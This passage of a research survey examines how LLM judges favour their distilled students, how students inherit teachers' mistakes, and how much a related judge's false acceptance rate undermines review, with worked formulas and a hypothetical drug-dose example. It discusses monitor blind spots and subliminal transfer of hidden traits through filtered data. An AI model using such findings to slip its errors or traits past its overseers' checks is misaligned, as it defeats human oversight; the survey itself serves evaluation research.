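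The team used GPT-4o to sort the benchmark questions into categories, and leakage was lowest in mathematics and higher in programming and writing. (The team counts programming as subjective, which is a little surprising because tests can settle whether a program works, but these judges read the code without running it.) GPT-4o also classified the reasons that judges gave, and leakage was generally lower for objective qualities such as completeness than for subjective ones such as fairness. This is probably because a judge relies less on style when it can work out the answer. But two judges that made the same arithmetical mistake would also agree, and nobody can tell how often that happened without an answer key.

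The mathematics result is still the more encouraging one for a developer reviewing a student. It suggests that the teacher's bias towards its student does least harm on questions with definite answers, such as the correct dose, so the main concern there is the teacher's own competence.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, whereas LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) uses human votes. Three versions of Vicuna, an open model that the team counts among GPT-4's students, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. The team takes this as a sign of substantial real-world impact and notes that the average shift was larger for the students than for the judge. But this evidence is much weaker than the controlled experiments. The three Vicuna models moved only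 four places in total on a list of 41 models. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and people and GPT-4 may disagree about the Vicuna models for reasons unrelated to their training.

### Tests of model families in 2026

The closest follow-up studies from 2026 compare existing models from the same family and do not train new students. Their results are mixed, and most of the effects are small.

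The largest example comes from a medical study by Ansari and colleagues, which included two models from each family. Judges ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so we can't tell from it whether a judge also favours the other model in its family.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a large teacher reviewing a small student, because its large judges rated smaller models from their own families. The large Gemma judge gave smaller Gemma models a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did. The large Llama judge gave smaller Llama models a win rate 2.6 points higher, but the large Qwen judge gave smaller Qwen models one 2.8 points lower.

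Newer judges gave similarly small differences in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 marked explanations of a model's inner workings. On a measure of task accuracy, each judge gave explanations by its own family's model a slightly higher mark than the other judge did (0.73 against 0.67 for GPT, and 0.90 against 0.85 for Gemini). For the quality of the descriptions, GPT-5.4 gave lower marks than Gemini 3.1 did to GPT's own work, and also to Claude's and Gemini's. The two judges ranked the four models in nearly the same order.

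*MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a benchmark on South Asian memes, adds human ratings. The judge, Qwen3 32B, gave a smaller Qwen model 3.27 out of 5, while people gave it 3.80. This alone doesn't rule out favouritism, since the judge scored all the models low. Its ranking of nine models, including the smaller Qwen model, is better evidence against favouritism because it almost exactly matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

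Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, varied the judge's character, meaning the dispositions and values that developers train into a model. Judges with different characters scored identical stories differently, but they only slightly favoured stories by a model with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family. Garg is concerned about oversight because the best monitor for a model may be one built on the same base, and that monitor may share the model's values and blind spots. The small preference doesn't remove this concern, because a judge can share an author's blind spots without favouring its work.

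These results are far below the 20% or more that Li found for some teachers and their students, but they don't contradict it. Li's students had learned to be assistants entirely from one teacher's answers, so they had no other source of style. A smaller model of the same family may have learned from many sources, and Li's scores fell sharply when the judge was a model related to the teacher. The judges here are also newer, and none of these studies repeated the student experiment with them, so it is unknown whether current models favour their students as strongly as Gemini 1.5 did.

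A repeat of Li's experiment could borrow the design of *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference. Each judge scores answers from every model family but never its own answers, and the analysis adjusts for quality. The study also records the probability the judge assigns to each answer, to estimate how much of any preference is due to familiarity. Li's experiment did not record this probability, and doing so would directly test whether familiarity explains a judge's preference for its student.

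### Judges that learn their teacher's taste

A developer who wants a cheaper judge can train a small model on a large model's verdicts. This makes the judge a student of the large model, and it may favour its teacher's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on the verdicts and written feedback of different teachers, then tested them on part of OffsetBias, a set of answer pairs designed to expose biased judges. In each pair, one model had written the better answer, and GPT-4 had been told to write a worse one, for example by going off topic or including factual errors. The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with human votes on ordinary answers from Chatbot Arena.

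| Source of the verdicts used for training | Correct on OffsetBias | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 32.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 56.5% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was the best at judging ordinary answers and the worst at judging GPT-4's deliberately bad ones. A developer who checked only the last column would choose it. Even the untrained judge was wrong about two-thirds of the time on OffsetBias, much worse than guessing, because the bad answers are designed to look attractive. The teacher's influence therefore accounts for only the difference in error rate between the rows.

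The bias could come from the verdicts, if GPT-4 picked its own answers too often, or from the written feedback, if GPT-4 praised qualities common in its own answers. To separate the two, Liu's team kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on the verdict. The judge taught by GPT-4 still did worse than the one taught by GPT-3.5, though the gap shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points. On a second training set, the gap grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points after filtering. Liu and colleagues conclude that both sources contribute, but these figures suggest that the feedback accounts for most of the bias. In the examples they examined, GPT-4's feedback praised citations and depth, and the judge trained on it rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that missed the question.

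A teacher can pass its preferences to a student even when the student trains only on task data the teacher has labelled. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that such students took on the teacher's leanings towards the opinions of particular demographic groups, for every student model and set of task data tested. Training can also weaken a preference. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters began with a strong bias against human-written summaries. Fine-tuning reduced this bias in every case, and after training on human text, the smaller judge chose human-written summaries almost exactly half the time.

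GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers in the OffsetBias test, so a judge that had learned to favour long, knowledgeable answers from any source would get the same low score as one that favoured GPT-4's in particular. A matched comparison would distinguish the two. Liu's team also tested only GPT-4 as the favoured teacher and left Claude and DeepSeek for later work.

To reduce the bias, the team used a second model to filter out doubtful verdicts and rewrite the feedback to focus on serious flaws. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, so the corrected judge still preferred the bad answer about six times in ten. Correcting only the feedback raised accuracy to 33.5%, and correcting only the verdicts raised it to 27.4%, which again suggests that the bias is passed on mainly through the feedback.

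If the developer in the orvexate example replaces the teacher with a small judge trained on the teacher's past reviews, the new judge will be cheaper to run but not independent of the teacher. It may favour the student's answers because they read like the teacher's, and if the teacher approved the daily dose in those reviews, the new judge will have learned to approve it too.

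## Finding which mistakes a student takes from its teacher

A student may give the same wrong answer as its teacher without having learned it from the teacher. A developer who wants to prevent the mistake has to know its source, which may be the teacher's answers, the student's base model (the model before distillation), or training on answers that the student lacks the knowledge to support.

### Inherited, leftover and guessed

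An inherited mistake usually enters through the teacher's stored answers, as the daily dose of orvexate did. On-policy distillation has no stored answers, but the teacher's grades can have the same effect. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares the probabilities teachers give to reasoning with right and wrong final answers to the same prompt. On some tasks, the teacher gave the reasoning with the wrong answer a higher probability more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size lowered that rate by only a few percentage points. When these probabilities serve as grades, they can steer a student towards a mistake even if the teacher would have answered correctly.

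A leftover mistake is one that distillation failed to correct. If the base model learned the wrong daily dose of orvexate from the web and no training prompt mentions the drug, the student will probably keep giving that dose. The teacher may make the same mistake, but it didn't cause the student's.

Correct training data can produce new mistakes by teaching the student to guess. Suppose the teacher correctly states the half-life (the time the body takes to clear half a dose) of each of a thousand drugs, and the base model can answer hardly any of these questions. The loss falls if the student memorises each figure. It also falls if the student only learns to answer such questions with a confident number of hours, because the teacher can answer them all and never writes "I don't know". When a user asks about some other drug, the student makes up a plausible number that neither its teacher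 nor its base model would have given.

### Style without the knowledge behind it

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT ran into this problem. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

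The students had certainly learned the manner. GPT-4 classed 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before the training and 98% after it, the same share as for ChatGPT. Their accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, went the other way:

| Model | Before training | After training on general chat | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
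| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% | – | – |

After the general training, the larger student answered 15% of the benchmark questions correctly and ChatGPT answered 31%, so on at least 16 of every 100 questions the student failed where ChatGPT was right. Those failures can't be copies of ChatGPT's answers. They could be left over from before the training, or they could be guesses, but Gudibande's team did not compare wrong answers question by question to find out. The team suspects that a conversational style clashes with the benchmark's exact-match scoring, so the student's drop from 20% to 15% may not mean that it lost knowledge.

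The team warned that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess, an argument it credits to earlier writers. Wee (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* and found that a small model gave more wrong answers after fine-tuning on a larger model's data than on data it had written itself. That fits the argument, although the larger model's data may also differ in other ways. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) chose its learning rate by weighing how quickly a model learned unknown facts against the false statements that the training induced.

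Later distillation has done much better, partly because developers start from stronger base models and train on worked reasoning with checked answers. Gudibande's team had predicted that a better base model would help more than additional imitation. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had the open model Kimi K3 explain 40,000 chemical reactions, then used the explanations to train two Qwen students to predict what a reaction produces. The 8-billion-parameter student rose from 1.2% correct to 31.0%, and to 42.8% after further training on its own output. Kimi K3 scored 57.4%, and the 27-billion-parameter student beat it after training on the same explanations.

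The teacher, Kimi K3, was shown the correct product while it wrote the explanations used to train the student. When it isn't shown the product, it often concludes that certain reactions, such as reductions, don't happen at all, because the dataset leaves out the chemical that drives them. The small student did much better than Kimi K3 on these reactions. It couldn't have learned the mistake from the training data, because the teacher hadn't made it there. The student did pick up the teacher's habit of rarely reconsidering its reasoning. It did so in every answer before training but in only 13% afterwards, close to the 11% in Kimi K3's explanations.

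### Measuring inheritance directly

The surest way to test whether a student takes a mistake from its teacher is to train the teacher to make it. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied preference leakage, trained teachers to end an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. Before this training, the students made the error at most once in 808 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on one such teacher's text raised the student's error rate by 19.8 percentage points, close to the teacher's own rate of 19.4%. Students in the other model families also ended up close to their teachers' rates.

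On-policy distillation gave two different results, depending on how the teacher's preferences entered the loss. In the forward form, training pushes the student towards whatever the teacher would write at each point. In the reverse form, which recent recipes use, the teacher grades the tokens that the student wrote, so a token the student hardly ever writes gets little correction or encouragement. Let p be the student's probability of making the error and q the teacher's. At a single two-way decision, one update moves the student's log-odds of the error, log(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to

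forward: 2(q − p)

reverse: 2p(1 − p) × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward push is about 0.4 and the reverse push is about 0.008, fifty times smaller. Over 42 training steps, the forward form raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 points on average, and the reverse form raised them by less than 0.05 points. The team acknowledges that the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its speed.

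But the reverse form doesn't reliably stop a student from learning the teacher's error. One student learned the error in three of eight runs when the team trained it for 210 steps. Another, which already made the error in roughly one sample in a thousand, learned it within the original 42 steps. So a student may learn the teacher's wrong dose if its base model says "once a day" even occasionally. The comparison is imperfect because each planted error depended on a single token, and most were formatting errors, not factual ones.

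Outside language models, researchers have counted errors that arise naturally. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise sprays of particles produced by top quarks. They paired six teachers with five students and also trained each student without a teacher as a control. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the control did. Where two teachers disagreed about a spray, a student was more likely to raise a false alarm if its own teacher had. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

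Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion using a similar control. They measure how often a student gives its teacher's answer, separately for inputs the teacher gets right and wrong, and subtract how often a model trained without the teacher gives that answer. In one image task, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, far more than on its right ones. With a different set of teachers, agreement on wrong answers rose by only about 0.2 points. Some of the imbalance between wrong and right answers is expected, because independently trained models already tend to agree on easy inputs, which leaves less room for agreement on right answers to grow.

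The two studies are compatible because a student can copy a high proportion of its teacher's mistakes and still make fewer mistakes overall if the teacher makes few. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilling language models does not guarantee more agreement with the teacher, and that in mathematics a student's accuracy was not significantly related to how much it agreed with its teacher. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a student has inherited from its teacher.

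### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting bad answers from the training data may not stop a student from inheriting its teacher's mistakes. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. The experimenter tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trains a student on the numbers. A filter that searches this data for cats finds nothing to remove, yet the student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

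The signal seems to lie in the exact choice of tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens, and masking those positions removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal.

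Cloud's team found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. The team's explanation is that two models with the same starting parameters respond to training in related ways, so training a student on the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the need for a shared base model. In its tests across model families, Qwen students trained on OLMo's numbers, and OLMo students trained on Qwen's, did not pick up the teacher's liking for cats, dogs or tigers. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which used base models rather than chat models, found transfer between models that did not share starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. It also found that the effect does not depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added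 parameters.

A different base model therefore makes subliminal transfer less likely without ruling it out. Most of the evidence concerns preferences, which are broader than a single wrong fact, so it is only weak evidence that a list of numbers can teach a student the wrong dose of orvexate. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a student trained on clean-looking data won't pick up its teacher's flaws.

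### The same mistake without a common teacher

Two models often make the same mistakes even when neither learned from the other. Their training data includes much of the same web text, and some questions have one very tempting wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

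Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but each factor added less than eight percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim's team controlled for such factors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, although the team knew of no public connection between them.

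The average was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Because models in general share wrong answers this often, a wrong answer shared by teacher and student is weak evidence that the student inherited it until it has been compared with a control.

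### Counting what distillation added

The following count separates the sources as far as answers alone allow.

1. Put N questions with correct labels to the teacher, the student and the student's base model, each on its own. Reduce every answer to what matters, such as the dose and how often to take it, so that different wording doesn't hide a match.
2. Count the teacher's mistakes, T, and the student's, S. If their mistakes were independent, both would err on about T × S / N questions.
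3. Count the questions on which both err, and then those on which they give the same wrong answer.
4. For each of the student's mistakes, check what the base model answered.

Suppose that on 1,000 questions the teacher errs on 100 and the student on 200. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to err on 100 × 200 / 1,000 = 20 questions. They would give the same wrong answer on fewer than that, about seven if each question had three equally tempting wrong options. If both instead err on 90 questions and give the same wrong answer on 80 of them, their errors are strongly dependent.

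The base model's answers show how much of this dependence existed before distillation:

| The student's wrong answer | Questions | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's, new since the base model | 35 | Inherited |
| Same as the teacher's, and the base model gave it too | 45 | Leftover |
| Not the teacher's, but the base model gave it | 70 | Leftover |
| Given by neither | 50 | Guess, or another side effect of training |

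Comparing only the total number of shared mistakes before and after distillation would hide part of the change. Suppose the base model gave the teacher's wrong answer on 60 questions, and distillation removed 15 of these shared mistakes and added 35 new ones. The total would rise by only 20, to 80. The 45 that remain from the base model matter just as much to a developer who wants the teacher to review the student, because the teacher makes the same mistake wherever the student's came from.

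Some of the 35 wrong answers may be easy mistakes to make, which any training would have produced. A second student, trained from the same base model on another teacher's answers to the same prompts, serves as a control. If it also gives 10 of those wrong answers, the remaining 25 or so suggest the first teacher's influence.

Aneesh's chemistry models show why counting joint failures isn't enough. On 5,000 test reactions, the teacher failed about 2,130 and the smaller student about 2,860, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 1,220. A higher count could come from inherited mistakes or from reactions that are hard for every model, and this student had trained on correct products. Counting the reactions where both gave the same wrong product would be more informative. The student's base model would be little help as a control because it got almost everything wrong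 and often just copied the starting material.

The answers should also be sampled several times. Li and Jiang's team tested one student that had inherited its teacher's mistake of closing lists early. It closed them early about as often as the teacher when it sampled normally, but its lists looked almost perfect when it always chose the most probable next token. Repeated sampling can also help with the last row of the table, because a student that gives a different half-life each time is probably guessing.

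An outsider may not know which model was the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that identifying it from the student alone is very difficult, but becomes feasible if the student can be compared with an earlier version of itself.

### Similar mistakes and higher marks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, condense this kind of comparison into one number, which they call CAPA. For multiple-choice questions it is

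κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, computed from the probabilities they give to each option and averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has k options,

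expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies alone would produce, and the maximum is 1. In the example above, with four options per question and each model putting all its probability on one option, the teacher and student agree on 790 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which is 0.87 of the questions. The agreement expected from accuracy alone is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.727, so κ is 0.52.

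The measure doesn't isolate identical mistakes. If the student failed all 100 questions that the teacher failed but never chose the same wrong option, κ would still be 0.27, because the same questions would be hard for both. κ is useful for comparing pairs of models, but it can't replace the count.

Goel's team used κ to test whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form, and calculated κ and each model's true accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. For every judge, the marks rose with similarity, with an average correlation of 0.84. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of its 7-billion-parameter relative's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama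 model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%.

Accurate models get higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between marks and similarity fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes higher marks. As Kim and colleagues point out, a judge that marks against its own answers gives credit for wrong answers it shares with the model, which would raise the model's marks even without favouritism.

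Goel's team also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes across 130 models from different developers. This held when they compared models of similar accuracy and left out pairs from the same developer, so the similarity is unlikely to come from one model being derived from another. A strong judge from another company may therefore share more of the teacher's mistakes than a weaker one would.

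## Counting the wrong answers that a related judge accepts

A mistake that a teacher and its student share gets past review only if the teacher accepts it. The rate to measure is therefore the false acceptance rate β, the share of the student's wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. To work out how many mistakes remain among the accepted answers, a developer needs two more numbers: p, the share of questions the student gets right, and a, the share of its right answers that the judge accepts. Then

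share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × β)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit of a review by how far this share exceeds the student's accuracy before review:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − p

The gain is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (β = a), and negative when it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

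### Inherited and other mistakes

A teacher probably doesn't accept all of its student's mistakes equally often. Let h be the share of the student's wrong answers that it inherited from the teacher. Then

β = h × (acceptance rate for inherited mistakes) + (1 − h) × (acceptance rate for other mistakes)

In a hypothetical example, a student answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It inherited 70% of its mistakes from the teacher, so h = 0.7. The teacher accepts 95% of the right answers, 80% of the inherited mistakes and 20% of the other mistakes.

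| Student's answers | Number | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 0.95 | 760 |
| Wrong, inherited | 140 | 0.80 | 112 |
| Wrong, other | 60 | 0.20 | 12 |

Here β is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The teacher accepts 884 answers, of which 124 (14%) are wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% before review to 86% among the accepted answers. If the teacher had accepted inherited mistakes at the same 20% rate as other mistakes, β would have been 0.2 and accuracy would have risen to 95%.

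A developer who measured β on an unrelated model's mistakes might well get 0.2, and would then release the student expecting 5% of its accepted answers to be wrong when the true figure was 14%. The teacher's review also raises the share of inherited mistakes, from 70% of all the student's errors to 90% of the errors the teacher accepts, so a second review by the same teacher would remove very little.

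The result depends heavily on h, and 0.7 is a high value. In the earlier example of counting shared mistakes, the teacher gave the same wrong answer as the student on only 80 of the student's 200 mistakes, even counting those left over from the base model. Applying the 0.8 rate to all 80 and the 0.2 rate to the other 120 gives β = 0.44, and about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Verifier gain doesn't account for the right answers a verifier rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also describes a specialised scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If both reviewed the invented student, about 9% of the answers accepted by the first would be wrong, compared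 with less than 1% for the second. But the second would reject nearly two-fifths of the student's right answers. The wrong answers used to test the scoring model were also artificial corruptions of right ones, which may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes by itself.

Verifier gain is similar to Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap, but it pools all the questions. If the student gives the daily dose of orvexate every time and the judge always rejects it, Song's gap is zero, but verifier gain counts the rejections in the judge's favor because the developer can withhold that answer. The pooled measure is suited to deciding which answers to release.

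### Judging oneself, one's family and other families

Lu's team tested 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks with checkable answers. Three tasks were synthetic (sudokus, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication), two were sets of mathematics problems, and four tested common sense or subject knowledge. Each judge reasoned step by step about an answer before marking it correct or incorrect. For the main results, the 21 models that had gone through post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families.

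Models that were better at the tasks accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of their family's, but slightly fewer of other families'. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged themselves, somewhat larger within the family, and largest across families. When models judged themselves, the gain didn't grow with their ability.

Some of that difference in gain doesn't come from kinship. A model that is right 90% of the time can add at most 10 points to its own accuracy by reviewing its answers, but it can add up to 60 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 40% of the time. For a strong judge, the other families include some very weak models, which have more room to improve and probably make more obvious mistakes. False acceptance rates don't have this ceiling, but a strong model's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, so they may be difficult for any judge to spot.

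Even after adjusting for this, Jin and colleagues found that their six judges of medical images accepted their own mistakes more readily. To test whether this was just a general preference for their own answers, the team ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the extra acceptance that judges gave their own answers was 7.1 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The judges varied widely. Gemma accepted its own wrong answers 36 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10 points more often than other models' right answers. For Phi-4, the gaps were 6 points for wrong answers and 13 for right ones. When the team compared odds instead of percentages and corrected for running six tests, the difference between wrong and right answers wasn't significant for any single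 judge. So there is some evidence that judges are especially lenient towards their own errors, but it isn't strong for any one model.

### Similar solutions, and students of the same teacher

Lu and colleagues then examined whether similarity between the models' solutions might be the cause. They took the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families and converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They measured the similarity of two models as the average similarity of their embeddings on the same problems. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

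The team repeated the analysis using the probability that a judge assigns to another model's text, and again found more false acceptances when that probability was higher. They first subtracted each writer's average across all judges, because some models write text that is predictable to every judge. This precaution is useful for assessing the familiarity account of self-preference.

Neither measure separates a shared style from a shared mistake, since two solutions that make the same mistake will be similar on both measures. As in the study by Goel and colleagues, similarity may also partly reflect ability, because accurate models' solutions look alike and their few mistakes may be hard to catch for other reasons. We would expect the correlation if judges overlook mistakes they would have made themselves, but it would probably also appear, at least weakly, if they didn't.

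The family that Lu's team calls DeepSeek, one of the four, is particularly relevant to distillation. It consists of four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen models on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1, so all four are students of one teacher. When they judged one another, the larger ones often accepted more wrong answers than the smaller ones did. Their verifier gains were minimal when they judged their own answers, limited when they judged each other's, and largest when they judged those of other families.

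This is fairly close to the orvexate case, but R1 itself is not among the 37 models, so the results show how its students judge each other but not how R1 would judge them. The students also share Qwen ancestry, so their common mistakes could predate the distillation. Lu's team counts the ordinary Qwen2.5 models as a different family from the DeepSeek students, even though they are related, which may have made the difference between related and unrelated models look smaller than it is.

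### What reasoning training changes

Lu's team compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions to see how post-training affects judging. Both families learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Post-training raised the accuracy of their answers by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from reviewing their own work. The Qwen3 models also became more lenient towards their family's mistakes. Both families became better at judging other families' answers, and Qwen3 improved more.

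In the comparison of self-review before and after training, both the judge and the answers changed. A better model has less room to improve, and its remaining mistakes are harder to catch, so its self-review could look worse even if its judgement had improved. The cross-family results are easier to interpret because the answers under review came largely from the same models both times.

Lu's team suspects that reasoning models gain little from a separate review because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek students', but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and four families are too few to establish the link. But the idea could explain why Lu's team found almost no gain from self-review in the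 newest families. Song and colleagues, who tested older base models, found that larger models gained more from it, relative to the room they had to improve.

A teacher with strong reasoning training may therefore judge unrelated models' outputs very well but its own poorly. Distillation makes judging the student more like judging itself, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Puzzles, mathematics and facts

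How much easier checking is than answering depends on the task. These are Song's results for three sizes of Qwen2 model that filtered their own answers, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for the gap:

| Parameters | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

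The largest model almost tripled its accuracy on four-by-four sudokus by discarding the solutions it judged wrong. On trivia, it answered far more questions correctly than the smaller models, but it was no better at identifying which of its answers were right. On school mathematics, the best single checking method raised each of these models' scores by 2.5 to 5.3 points.

Lu's team found the same division with newer models and with judges from other families. Gains were larger on mathematics problems, sudokus and logic puzzles. They were smaller on matrix multiplication, because a judge has to redo the calculation to check it, and on knowledge questions, because a judge needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. Even on mathematics and puzzles, models gained little from judging themselves, so a related judge is still a problem when answers are easy to check.

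Checking can still help with facts that a model has only partly learned. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When they showed it scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. That is a low β of 0.12, but the researchers had made up the false scores, so GPT-5.4 may accept its own mistakes at a different rate.

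Davidson's team also compared large models with smaller versions that it treats as distilled from them. The smaller versions were still better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. A developer who uses a distilled model as the judge to save money may therefore find that it reliably approves the right dose of orvexate but approves the wrong dose nearly as often.

### Better students make subtler mistakes

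Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured β for students of different sizes with the same judge. They studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question, a judge reviews each answer, and a stronger model redoes the ones the judge rejects. The students were Qwen2.5 models and the judges were OpenAI models. Each judge saw the problem and the student's working but not the correct answer, which the team used only to count mistakes.

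On school mathematics, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter student. The rates for the three largest students, from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank. The judge came from a different developer than the students, which had not yet trained on any OpenAI corrections, so β can exceed one half even when the judge has not taught the student.

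Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges were less likely to reject a wrong answer when a stronger model had written it. They recognised right answers more often on easy problems, but the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong answers. This suggests that judges accept strong models' mistakes because those mistakes are more convincing, not merely because they occur on harder problems.

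The judge can therefore accept more mistakes from a better student, even though that student makes fewer. If a student is wrong on half of its questions and β is 0.12, the judge accepts 6 mistakes per 100 questions. If a better student is wrong on a fifth of its questions and β is 0.55, the judge accepts 11. A developer has to measure β again whenever the student improves. A rise in β after distillation isn't enough to show that the student inherited its teacher's mistakes.

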